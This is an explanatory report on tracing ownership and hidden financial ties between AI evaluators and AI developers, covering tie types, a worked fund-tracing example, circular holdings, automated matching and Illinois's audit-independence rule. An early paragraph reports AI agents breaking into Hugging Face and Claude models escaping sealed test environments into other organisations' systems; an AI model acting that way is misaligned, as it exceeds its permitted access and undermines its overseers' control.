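# Tracing beneficial owners and hidden financial ties between AI evaluators and AI developers

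## Who evaluates AI developers, and what counts as a financial tie

AI developers are companies that train advanced AI systems. AI evaluators are outside organisations that test those systems or audit the developers' safety practices. Governments, customers and investors who cannot inspect the systems themselves rely on evaluators' reports. This makes sense only if the evaluator has little to gain from a flattering result, so careful readers will want to know who owns the evaluator, who pays it, who lends to it and what investments its staff hold. Some of this information is public, but some cannot be traced past a shareholder list that names only a middleman or a private fund that does not disclose its investors.

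### The evaluators

Nonprofits do much of the evaluation. METR tests advanced models and reviews developers' risk reports, Transluce studies how models behave, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks. Goodfire, a start-up with outside investors, is closer to the industry. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Large professional firms also evaluate models. The consulting company Accenture evaluates Anthropic's through its AI business, Faculty. Governments run testing institutes, and NAAIMES (2026), a ten-member network that includes Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, works on shared methods for them.

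Demand for outside evaluation rose sharply in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Six companies then promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Illinois passed a law requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028.

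For now, AI developers mostly choose their own evaluators, a concern experts raised in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an unequal relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

### Owning, profiting and controlling

Different people can hold different parts of the ownership of a company. For example, the owner of a family bakery set up as a company might die and leave all her shares to her ten-year-old son, in a trust that her brother runs. The brother would then appear on the bakery's list of shareholders and vote on who manages the business and whether to sell it, while the profits would go to the boy.

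The brother is the **holder of record**, the person or firm named in the company's own list of shareholders. Since he holds the shares for someone else, he is also a **nominee**. Some lawyers use that word only for a holder who just follows instructions, but the broader sense is more useful for tracing because in both cases the person listed is not the one who gets the money. The boy has the **economic interest**, a right to gain or lose money depending on how a company does, with or without votes. The brother has **control**, the power to decide how a company acts or how its shares are voted, but no economic interest.

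A **beneficial owner** is the person who ultimately profits from or controls a holding, regardless of whose name it is in. Both the boy and his uncle fit that definition. Laws define the term more narrowly and differ from one another, so one might require the bakery to name the uncle and another the boy. Control can also change without any change to the list of shareholders, as it would if the boy turned eighteen and his uncle agreed to vote as he asked.

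Most holdings of interest have more than one layer. **Look-through** means following a holding through each intermediate company, fund or trust until one reaches people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who owns no shares in a developer but owns units of an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that trades like a single share. If the fund holds shares in the developer, or in another company that owns part of the developer, the auditor has an "indirect" stake. The paper recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the developer under audit and disclose indirect conflicts, and that everyone else on the audit disclose any equity they hold. A total ban would be simpler but could leave too few qualified auditors, because many of the people who know the field best own such shares.

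"Indirect" describes how a stake is held, and an indirect stake can be any size. A pension saver with an index fund has an indirect interest of perhaps a few pounds in a developer. A wealthy investor in a private fund whose largest asset is that developer's shares also has an indirect interest, and it may be most of what she owns. Brundage and colleagues accept that such edge cases need more detailed rules than anyone has yet written.

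### The kinds of tie

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they evaluate, but evaluators can have at least six other kinds of financial ties to developers.

| Tie | Who gains, and how | Would an ownership search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | The shareholder gains if the company's value rises. The evaluator may own part of the developer, the developer part of the evaluator, or one investor part of both. | Sometimes. It depends on the size of the stake and on what stands between the company and the person. |
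| Loans | The lender earns interest and loses if the borrower fails. The borrower gets cash and may need the lender's patience later. | No. A lender is not an owner, though accounts or public filings may mention the debt. |
| Fees | The evaluator earns income and may hope for repeat work. | No. The contract would show it, or a statement by either side. |
| Supply or partnership contracts | Both firms earn from business that has nothing to do with the evaluation. | No. Press releases often announce the deal and leave out the sums. |
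| Free computing or model access | The evaluator saves money and can do work it could not otherwise do. | No. Outsiders depend on the evaluator or the developer to report it. |
| Donations | A nonprofit gets its budget. A donor who owns developer shares gains if those shares rise. | No. A nonprofit has no shareholders to trace, and a list of donors does not show what the donors own. |
| Holdings of staff and their families | The individual evaluator, or a relative, gains if the developer's value rises. | Rarely. The search starts from the evaluator's owners, and an employee's stake in a developer is usually too small for a register. |

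So an ownership search covers only one of the seven rows reasonably well. Even there it can miss owners, because registers usually require an owner to be named only if their stake reaches a threshold.

Different ties also create different incentives. A shareholder's potential gain has no limit, so a shareholder cares about anything that affects the developer's value, including a bad safety report. A lender receives the agreed interest however well the developer does, so it cares mainly that the developer survives. An evaluator that earns fees from a developer has a reason to keep that developer satisfied. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

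A rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes the crudest problem, but an evaluator may still favor a developer in the hope of being hired again. Financial auditors deal with this by looking at how much of a firm's income comes from one client, and Brundage and colleagues cite usual benchmarks of 10% or 15% of annual fees. These benchmarks fit AI badly, because an evaluator whose whole income comes equally from five developers gets 20% from each and exceeds both. The evaluator could lower that share by working for other kinds of client, or the profession could set a higher limit, though Brundage and colleagues leave open what that limit should be.

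An evaluator's other business with a developer can outweigh the evaluation fee. Accenture and Anthropic ran a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, before Accenture became Anthropic's evaluator. In an open letter described by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with some of the access its employees have, should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists both selling services to a developer and taking payment from it as sources of conflict. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are evaluators that a government licenses or designates,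 be barred from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. It borrows this rule from the American law that bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients.

Free computing can influence an evaluator even though no money reaches it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, consider who can take the resource away. They count an evaluator as only partly in control of its own work if a company can withdraw its computing credits at will, but as in control for the length of the grant if a charity funds it. An evaluator that depends on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could lead the company to deny it access next time, even if nobody threatens it. The distinction is useful for judging pressure during a project, but less useful for establishing what the charity's donors own or what happens when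 the grant comes up for renewal.

Ties through staff and relatives are the easiest to overlook. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should step aside from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, tests such rules with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company, and their father invests in it. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and sets up an evaluator with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary.

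Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, a standard that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, wrote for its field. He argues that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. That is a fair criticism of the checklist, but it is a little less damaging to the standard as a whole, which also has a general requirement that evaluators disclose relevant conflicts. An evaluator would have to disclose these conflicts under that requirement, but a careless one could answer every checklist question truthfully and still leave them out.

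A financial tie can also work against the developer under evaluation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If Anthropic still has its stake, Goodfire is assessing a competitor of one of its owners, and that owner might welcome a harsh report. As Bak-Coleman points out, the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a rule for this situation. A guideline panel member with ties to a rival manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned.

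### Disclosed, findable and hidden ties

An outsider can do more about a tie that has been made public. Transluce, a nonprofit, published the terms of its work with OpenAI before the work began, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing, supplies devices, lends desk space and must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Readers can judge these terms without having to uncover them first.

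Other ties are not mentioned in the evaluation but are public elsewhere. Bak-Coleman found that a researcher credited in a METR report on several developers' risks, including OpenAI's, had recently left OpenAI. The move is listed on the researcher's website but not in the report's AEF-1 checklist. The checklist covers only staff who work for the developer while evaluating it, so the omission broke no rule. (The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.) A past job is not in itself a financial tie, but it is a reason to ask about one. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and Brundage and colleagues note that people who leave a privately held developer may struggle to sell those shares quickly. Bak-Coleman does not show that this researcher held any shares in OpenAI.

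Outsiders cannot find some ties through any lawful search. Funds usually don't have to publish the names of their limited partners, the investors who supply money but do not manage the fund. Loan agreements between private companies can stay private, and evaluation contracts mostly do. Brundage and colleagues describe these contracts as individually negotiated and confidential, with terms that regulators and the public rarely see. They add that developers sometimes do not name the evaluators they used, which leaves an outsider with no starting point for a search. An outsider who searches thoroughly and finds nothing cannot tell whether the evaluator has no tie or a well-hidden one, and should report only that the search found nothing.

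### Why a tie does not prove a biased result

An evaluator has a conflict of interest when they have a duty to report honestly but also stand to gain from a particular answer, even if this doesn't affect what they report. A result is biased when it differs from what an evaluator with no such stake would have reported from the same evidence. Tracing ownership can establish a conflict of interest, but establishing bias requires examining the evaluation itself.

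METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. METR depended on Anthropic for non-public material, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms. It nonetheless concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusions, and it criticised the sample size and question framing of the staff survey behind them. This is decent evidence that dependence on a developer need not produce a favourable verdict. However, it is a single review, and dependence can also influence an evaluator in less visible ways, such as which questions it decides to pursue.

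The best-known case on the other side comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that sold securities paid rating agencies to grade them. Kalkar and colleagues recall that a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another, and that securities built on risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. If clients move to lenient raters, those raters grow, and the market becomes biased even if every analyst believes their own grades. Individuals can be biased in a similar way. Kalkar and colleagues cite research showing that bias can affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue without any conscious intent, and forensic laboratories have had to build safeguards for that reason. An evaluator's statement that money made no difference is therefore weak evidence, even if it is sincere.

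Better evidence comes from having a team with no tie to the developer repeat the tests, or from checking whether the published data support the conclusion. Both checks need the underlying material, which is often unavailable for the deepest evaluations. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and lets OpenAI ask it to remove confidential information from other results. The public has only the evaluator's word for whatever is withheld, so that is where it matters most who owns or funds the evaluator.

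## A worked example: tracing an evaluator's owners through a fund and a holding company

Tracing is easiest to follow on an invented case. A private fund owns 40% of an evaluator, and the evaluator's founders and staff own the rest. A holding company supplied 60% of the fund's money. Two people own the holding company half and half, and one of them is an investor called Vance. Her share of the evaluator's profits comes from multiplying along the chain:

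0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%

Of every dollar the evaluator pays its owners, 40 cents goes to the fund. The fund passes 24 cents of that to the holding company, which passes 12 cents to Vance. In practice she would get a little less, because the firm that manages a fund usually keeps part of the gains. If it kept 20%, she would get 9.6 cents.

The general partner, the firm that manages the fund, normally decides how the fund votes, and the limited partners have little say. If Vance controls the general partner, she casts the votes on the whole 40%, however little of the money is hers. That is not a majority, but it may be enough to choose the evaluator's board if the other shareholders each hold a few per cent. Her economic interest is still 12%, and that figure does not show her voting power, so a careful tracer reports both the 12% and the 40%.

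### Which number the law asks for

Laws differ on which of the two counts. In October 2022 a law firm asked the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that works on common rules for banks, how to work out indirect ownership under the directive then in force. The law firm described three tests that firms were using, which give different results for Vance. The question is still marked as under review.

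| Test | What it requires | Is Vance a beneficial owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | The shares multiplied together exceed 25%. | No. She has 12%. |
| Rolling | Every share in the chain exceeds 25%. | Yes. The shares are 40%, 60% and 50%. |
| Dominance | Someone controls, with more than 50%, an entity that owns more than 25% of the company. | Not through her money, since she has only half of the holding company. Yes, if controlling the general partner counts as controlling the fund. |

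The law firm objected to multiplication because owners can easily get around it. In a chain of 100%, 100%, 50% and 50%, the person at the top holds exactly 25% and escapes a rule that applies only above 25%. German practice avoids this by not multiplying. According to Deloitte's *Geldwäsche Compliance*, a guide to Germany's money-laundering rules, a person has to hold more than 50% at each level. The Government of British Columbia's *Indirect control through two or more intermediate entities or persons* also uses control as the test, so someone who controls every company above a 25% shareholder has indirect control of the full 25%.

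The European Union has put both approaches into one regulation, which applies from July 2027. Its ownership test multiplies the stakes along each chain, adds the results and covers anyone who reaches 25%, so it would cover the law firm's example. Its control test requires 50% plus one share at each level, or control by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the board. Vance does not meet the first test, and she does not meet the second through her stake in the holding company, which is exactly half. But if she controls the general partner, she is a beneficial owner of the evaluator, because she controls an entity that directly owns at least 25% of it.

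The regulation has a separate test for investment funds, which covers anyone with 25% of a fund's units. Vance indirectly holds 30% of them (0.6 × 0.5). She could be a beneficial owner of the fund but not of the evaluator, and a tracer who looked up only the evaluator would miss her.

### The search, document by document

The search starts with the evaluator's shareholder list. British companies file this information, but most private American companies don't, so the tracer may have to ask for it. The list proves who the holders of record were on a certain date, in this case the founders, the staff and the fund. It cannot prove that a holder keeps the profits. British share registers often show a nominee company in place of the investor, according to a proposal to amend ISO 20022, a standard for messages between financial firms.

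The tracer next looks up the fund's general partner in the **company registry**. A registry is good evidence of a company's existence, registration number and directors. It is weaker evidence of ownership, because companies usually declare their own owners and can leave out small ones. In this case the registry shows that a salaried fund manager owns the general partner, and Vance's name does not appear.

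An American fund that raises money privately generally files a short notice called **Form D**, which gives the amount raised, the number of investors and the names of the people in charge. The fund in the example has raised $100 million from nine investors, but the form does not name them.

The tracer then searches published **accounts** for any mention of the fund and finds that the holding company's accounts list a $60 million investment in it. That gives the 60%, and the holding company's registry entry gives Vance's half. Accounts can also reveal loans and dealings with related parties, and they are stronger evidence if an outside auditor has checked them. But they describe a single date, often more than a year ago, and small companies may publish almost nothing. The tracer was also lucky that the investor was a company, because a person would have had no published accounts.

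**Court records** can reveal contracts that no registry holds. Vance and her co-owner have fallen out, and he claims in a sworn statement that she picks the fund's investments and tells the salaried manager how to vote. This is only his side of the dispute, but it is a good lead. Finding no court case would have meant little, because most co-owners never sue each other.

The remaining step is to question the people involved directly and ask for a signed declaration. Vance admits the arrangement and hands over the agreement behind it, so the salaried manager is a nominee even in the narrow sense that some lawyers prefer. Open Ownership's *How to capture information on nominees in beneficial ownership data* advises recording both the nominee and the person who gives the instructions.

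A declaration proves what someone claimed on a certain day and can expose them to penalties if they lied, but it does not prove that the claim is true. The evaluator's managers could also honestly declare that they knew of no tie to a developer, because the fund never told them who its investors were. So the tracer needs a declaration from someone at every level, and each should cover shares, options and loans involving any developer that the evaluator tests.

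### Recording what the search found

Open Ownership, a nonprofit that promotes ownership transparency, publishes a common data format called the Beneficial Ownership Data Standard. Canada, Nigeria and Latvia are among the countries that have adopted it or are doing so, according to Open Ownership's *An open solution for interoperability*. Each entry is a dated claim about a person, an entity or a relationship between them. Open Ownership's *Schema reference* treats shareholding and voting rights as separate types of interest, so the data can include both Vance's 12% of the shares and her 40% of the votes. A separate field gives the source type, such as an official register or the company's own declaration, and whether anyone has verified the claim.

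It helps to record a degree of confidence separately from the source type. A simple scale would be "high" when two independent records agree, "medium" for a single official or audited record, and "low" for one person's word. Two databases that both take their data from the company's own declaration are not independent, so they count as one record.

| Claim | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The fund owns 40% of the evaluator. | Shareholder list, fund manager's declaration | High |
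| The holding company supplied 60% of the fund's money. | Holding company's audited accounts for the amount, Form D for the total | Medium |
| Vance owns 50% of the holding company. | Registry, co-owner's sworn statement | High |
| Vance directs the general partner. | Co-owner's sworn statement, signed agreement | High |
| Eight other investors supplied 40% of the fund's money. | Form D for their number; the fund manager refused to name them | Identities unknown |

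The ownership trail ends at the last row, and the reason matters because a fund that refuses to answer deserves more suspicion than one that nobody asked. The data standard has separate codes for an owner who is exempt from disclosure, one who has not provided the information, and one about whom the data's publisher has no information. It also distinguishes an "anonymous" person, whom somebody has identified but not named publicly, from an "unknown" one.

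Even an incomplete trail can limit how large an owner's share could be. Open Ownership's *Beneficial Ownership Visualisation System* treats an unknown share as anything from 0% to 100% and multiplies the lowest and highest values separately. Each of the eight unnamed investors could therefore have between 0% and 16% of the evaluator's profits through this fund (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). Stakes that registers report in bands need the same treatment. If a register gave Vance's stake in the holding company only as "25% to 50%", her share of the evaluator would be between 6% and 12%.

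### Circular holdings

Simple multiplication goes wrong when companies own shares in each other. Suppose a person owns 70% of company X, X owns 50% of company Y, and Y owns 10% of X. The single chain gives the person 35% of Y (0.7 × 0.5). Now let Y pay out $100 to its shareholders. X gets $50 and passes it on to its own shareholders, so that $35 goes to the person and $5 goes back to Y. Y pays out that $5 as well, and another $1.75 reaches the person. The amounts shrink by the same factor on every round:

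35 + 1.75 + 0.0875 + … = 35 / (1 − 0.05) = 36.8

So the person's real share of Y is 36.8%. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (2020) uses the same idea, defining "integrated ownership" as the total flow of dividends along all direct and indirect routes.

With more companies, it is easier to use a matrix, a table of numbers with its own rules for multiplication. The matrix of direct holdings, A, has a row for each owner and a column for each entity owned.

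| | Person | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| **X** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Y** | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Multiplying A by itself gives all the chains with two links, multiplying by A again gives those with three, and so on. The sum of all chains has a short form:

I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the power of −1 means the matrix inverse. The person's row in the result is 1, 0.737 and 0.368. The last two numbers are the person's shares of X and Y, and the 1 can be ignored. As a check, the shares of Y held by the person and by the outside shareholders, who own the remaining 20% of X and 50% of Y, should add up to 100%. They do with the matrix, but counting only the single chains gives 95%.

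Glattfelder and Battiston (2009), in *Backbone of complex networks of corporations*, note that the method works as long as the largest eigenvalue of A, a measure of how much survives each round, is below one. They say this is always true of ownership networks, but it can fail in real data. If a register lists two companies as each other's only owners, the money goes round forever and the sum has no limit. Polovnikov, Pospelov and Skougarevskiy (2021), in *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks*, avoid this by giving each extra link in a chain slightly less weight than the one before, for example 0.999 as much.

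The matrix measures economic interests but is a poor guide to control. The person in the example has a majority of X and so decides how X votes its 50% of Y, which is much more power than 36.8% suggests. In networks with many loops, the calculation can instead overstate control. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, warn that simply adding up control along every path severely overstates the power of companies in a loop and of the shareholders above them.

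Most tracers will rarely need the matrix. Polovnikov and colleagues studied Britain's register of people with significant control, which covers 4.2 million active companies, and found only 517 companies in loops, most of them in pairs. But the register lists only holders with more than 25% of a company or equivalent power over it, so a 10% stake like Y's would not normally appear. Vitali and colleagues used a commercial database that includes smaller holdings and found a group of about 1,300 companies that all owned parts of each other, directly or indirectly. Three quarters of them were financial firms, so loops are more likely to matter when the evaluator's investors are large financial institutions.

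### What each stake is worth

Suppose Vance also owns 0.2% of a developer that the evaluator tests, and the developer is worth $1 trillion. The evaluator pays out its entire profit of $10 million a year, so her 12% brings her $1.2 million. Her stake in the developer is worth $2 billion. If the developer's value rises by 1%, she gains $20 million, which is almost 17 years of income from the evaluator.

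She might still want to protect the evaluator's reputation, but her stake in the developer is worth far more. If a buyer would pay 15 times annual profit for the whole evaluator, her stake in it is worth $18 million. She could lose all of that and still come out ahead if the developer's value rose by 1%. The percentages are misleading because her 0.2% of the developer looks trivial beside her 12% of the evaluator.

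She may still want an honest report. If the evaluator missed a flaw that later cut the developer's value by 5%, she would lose $100 million, so she has good reason to want thorough testing if she plans to hold her shares for years, but much less if she plans to sell next month. To influence a report, she would also need some power over the evaluator, so her 40% of the votes matters as well as her 12% of the profits.

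Credit ratings offer the best evidence that such ties make a difference. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) covers the rating agency Moody's from 2001 to 2010, when two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of it. Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which the two had important investments more favourably than its competitors Standard & Poor's and Fitch did. InsuranceNewsNet reports that the gap with Standard & Poor's was almost half a step on the rating scale across more than 900 new bonds. The researchers estimated that this saved the issuing companies almost half a million dollars per bond per year. They found no such favouritism before Moody's became a public company in 2000. In an earlier version of the study, Kedia and Rajgopal found that the gap grew with the size of the investors' stake in the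 rated company and with how long they had held it.

This is fairly strong evidence of bias, because a difference that appears only after the ownership changes is hard to attribute to the companies. It doesn't show that Berkshire or Davis ever asked for anything, since knowing who the big shareholders were may have been enough to influence analysts. The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls* compares Berkshire's companies with a weighted mix of similar companies that had no such tie, and estimates that the effect peaked at nearly two notches in 2005.

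### Why the search runs from both ends

The researchers could compare Moody's shareholders with those shareholders' investments because both were public. Someone tracing Vance has no list of what she owns. Most registers and shareholder lists identify a company's owners, and few identify the companies a person owns. The practical solution is to trace ownership upward from the evaluator and, separately, from the developer, and look for names that appear in both searches, because neither search alone would reveal the conflict. The first search goes from the evaluator to the fund, the holding company and Vance. The second might start with the developer's shareholder list, pass through one or more layers of investment vehicles, and also reach Vance.

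Working from both ends also saves effort. Suppose every company has ten owners and every owner has stakes in ten companies. Going up three levels from the evaluator reaches 1,000 owners, and going down three levels from each of them reaches a million companies to check. Going up three levels from both the evaluator and the developer reaches 2,000 owners.

The two searches may lead to the same entity before they reach a person. The fund might own developer shares itself, or its manager might run a second fund that does. The tracer should therefore compare every name found along the way, not just the people at the top.

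When an evaluator's owners are big institutions, some overlap with the developer's owners is almost certain. *Semiparametric Estimation of a Credit Rating Model* (Jiang, 2019) reports that 90% of the bonds Moody's rated between 2001 and 2016 came from companies in which Moody's own shareholders had invested. A shared shareholder therefore means little until the tracer knows how large both stakes are.

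For the same reason, a tracer should set the stopping point in dollars. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017), which built ownership chains from over 71 million links, dropped a chain once the multiplied share fell below 0.1%. That cutoff suits a map of the world economy, but 0.1% of a $1 trillion developer is worth $1 billion.

### How well automated tracing works

Software can follow ownership chains well when the links are in the data. Polovnikov and colleagues tested their method on British subsidiaries whose parent companies had named them in American stock-market filings. The method identified the right ultimate parent for 96.1% of 1,007 subsidiaries, while a measure based on direct holdings was right for 38.5%. Only 39% of the subsidiaries were owned directly by their ultimate parent, and the longest chain had 11 companies in between.

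The 96.1% excludes 355 other links that appeared in the filings but that the researchers could not find in the British register. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 71%. The test also used corporate groups, in which a parent controls everything below it. A chain of partial stakes through a private fund, like Vance's, is probably harder to trace.

Some of those 355 links went missing because the same company had different names in the two sources. Deciding whether two records describe the same company or person is called entity matching, and computers have become very good at it. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, tested it on 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources, mostly labelled by human analysts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share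 of true matches found. A rule-based program scored 91.3% and the best language model 99.0%. The rule-based score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "same" would score 87.0%. The rules tended to match too much, for example giving a near-maximum match score to two men on a Pakistani list who had the same name but different fathers and identity numbers.

However, two records must be paired before they can be compared, and Smith and colleagues left out pairs with no name, number or other detail in common. A parent and its subsidiary often form such a pair, because they are different companies and may have unrelated names. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) tested methods for finding ownership links, using the parent companies that suppliers to the American government had declared. When the companies had identical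 names, all but one of the methods found every link, and the other missed under 1%. When the names had no distinctive word in common, no method found more than 4.7% of the links.

Better matching would not help much, because software first shortlists likely pairs from billions of possible ones, and 93.2% of the links without a common word were not on any of Gupta's shortlists. Most of these links were real. Gupta confirmed 64.2% of a sample using the subsidiary lists that American listed companies file, compared with 0.16% when he used the wrong company's list. The true figure is probably higher, since those lists can omit minor subsidiaries. The declared parents were not fully reliable either. Gupta could compare two versions of the same government data for 248 suppliers, and they named substantially different parents in 18.5% of cases.

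Registration numbers identify companies more reliably than names do. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) grouped about a million Swiss company records by name and checked the result against official company numbers. About 73% of the matched pairs were the same company, but the method found only 42% of the pairs it should have matched. People generally have no such number in the registry, so the final step from a company to a person like Vance still depends on names, birth dates and addresses, or on asking her.

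## Illinois's ban on financial interests between auditor and developer

Vance, the investor in the worked example, had 40% of the votes in an evaluator and $2 billion in a developer that the evaluator tested. Whether that developer could hire the evaluator for an audit under Illinois law would depend on one sentence in the law, which does not mention investors.

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Senate had passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

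### What the law requires

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a framework. From 1 January 2028, it must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency.

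The developer may not hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". It may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results. The auditor's report must list the staff who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact trade secrets and material that affects security, but an auditor's shareholding is unlikely to count as either, so most staff conflicts should become public.

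The report does not have to name the auditor's owners, investors or lenders. An auditor could describe excellent procedures and list every employee's shares without revealing who owns the firm.

The ban also covers only the auditor that checks compliance. Developers use other outside organisations to test their models, and the Act requires developers to describe how they use these testers but does not require the testers to be independent. A developer could therefore own the evaluator that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons, and hire an independent auditor to confirm that it had followed its framework. The auditor might criticise this arrangement, but the Act does not require the auditor to look for one.

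Only the developer can be fined, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that conceals a stake, and the ban makes no exception for a developer that did not know about the stake. A careful developer would therefore ask for signed declarations before hiring an auditor, much as the tracer did in Vance's case.

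### "Financial interest" and "affiliate"

The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, and a loan from one party to the other probably does too, because the lender loses money if the borrower fails. Ordinary business contracts are harder to classify. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* interprets the bill as allowing no financial interest except payment for the audit. If the audit fee is a financial interest that needs its own exception, a consulting contract between the two companies could also be a financial interest, and therefore banned.

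The narrower reading is that an interest "in" a company means a stake in it, such as shares or debt, and doesn't include being its supplier. This fits the law's wording better, but it leaves out business relationships, which are a large source of pressure on auditors. If Anthropic wanted Accenture, its partner in a joint business group, as its Illinois auditor, McDermott's reading could rule Accenture out because of the partnership, while the narrower reading would allow it.

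The Act defines an "affiliate" as anyone who controls a company, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. But it uses the term only when adding up a developer's revenue to see whether the Act applies. The ban mentions only the developer and the third party.

This gap was already in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May. Legislators later changed other parts of the text, such as removing two sentences about who counts as the developer of a modified model. The independence sentence remained unchanged in the version that both houses passed.

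Courts often presume that a legislature acted deliberately when it used a defined term in one place and left it out in another. That presumption would exclude affiliates from the ban. But the omission may well have been an oversight, since both houses voted within eight days of the amendment's filing. A lawyer arguing for a wider ban could also point out that the Act calls for an "independent" audit that follows generally accepted auditing standards. Standards for American financial auditors require independence, but AI safety auditing has no settled standards, so it is unclear how much the reference to auditing standards adds.

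### Four ties tested against the ban

The table below shows how the ban's text applies to four ties that a search might find. The third column shows what would change if the ban also covered affiliates of both parties.

| Tie | Does the ban cover it as written? | Would it if it included affiliates? | Must the audit report mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's parent company owns shares in the developer. | Probably not | Yes | No |
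| An investor in the auditor owns shares in the developer. | No | Only if the investor controls the auditor | No |
| A partner at the auditor owns an index fund that includes the developer. | Probably not | Probably not | Perhaps, if the partner works on the audit |
| The same bank lends to the auditor and the developer. | No | No | No |

The most troubling case is an auditor whose parent company owns shares in the developer. If the parent owns $1 billion of those shares and the auditor earns $5 million a year from audits, the parent could lose far more from a bad report than the auditor makes in fees. The parent also chooses the auditor's directors. But the ban does not apply, because it covers only the auditor's own interests and the auditor itself owns no shares.

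The result is different if the developer, rather than the auditor, has a parent company. The ban is not limited to direct interests, and an auditor that owned shares in Alphabet would profit when Alphabet's subsidiary Google did well. The ban would therefore probably stop that auditor from auditing Google, but not an auditor whose parent owned the shares. It is hard to think of a good reason for that difference.

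Vance is an example of the second tie. Including affiliates in the ban might cover her, because 40% of the votes can amount to control when the other shareholders are small, but the Act gives no percentage for control. Even the wider ban would not cover an investor with the same 12% of the profits and no votes. That investor would have less power over the auditor than Vance, though the auditor's managers might still want to please her if they hoped she would invest again.

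In the index fund example, a partner with $500,000 in a fund that has 3% of its money in the developer has $15,000 at stake, and gains $150 if the developer's value rises by 1%. No reasonable person would expect that to change an audit, but the ban has no minimum size. If a court counted indirect holdings and treated every partner's savings as the firm's own, almost any firm whose partners had pensions would be disqualified from auditing a listed developer. A court would want to avoid that result, most easily by reading the ban as covering only what the firm itself holds. But that reading would also exclude the parent company's $1 billion stake from the ban. A minimum size in the law would have allowed courts to apply the ban to large indirect holdings without disqualifying firms over small ones.

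Illinois's ban doesn't cover an auditor and developer that merely borrow from the same bank, however it is read, because neither has an interest in the other. The shared lender could still influence the audit. A bank that had lent billions to the developer might not want a damaging report, and an auditor behind on its own loan might know that. The detailed US rule for financial auditors has provisions on loans, but Illinois has nothing similar.

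As the last column of the table shows, three of the four ties need not appear in the audit report, even when the auditor knows about them and follows the Act exactly. Anyone tracing ownership would have to find them by searching upward through the owners of both the auditor and the developer.

### The federal bill

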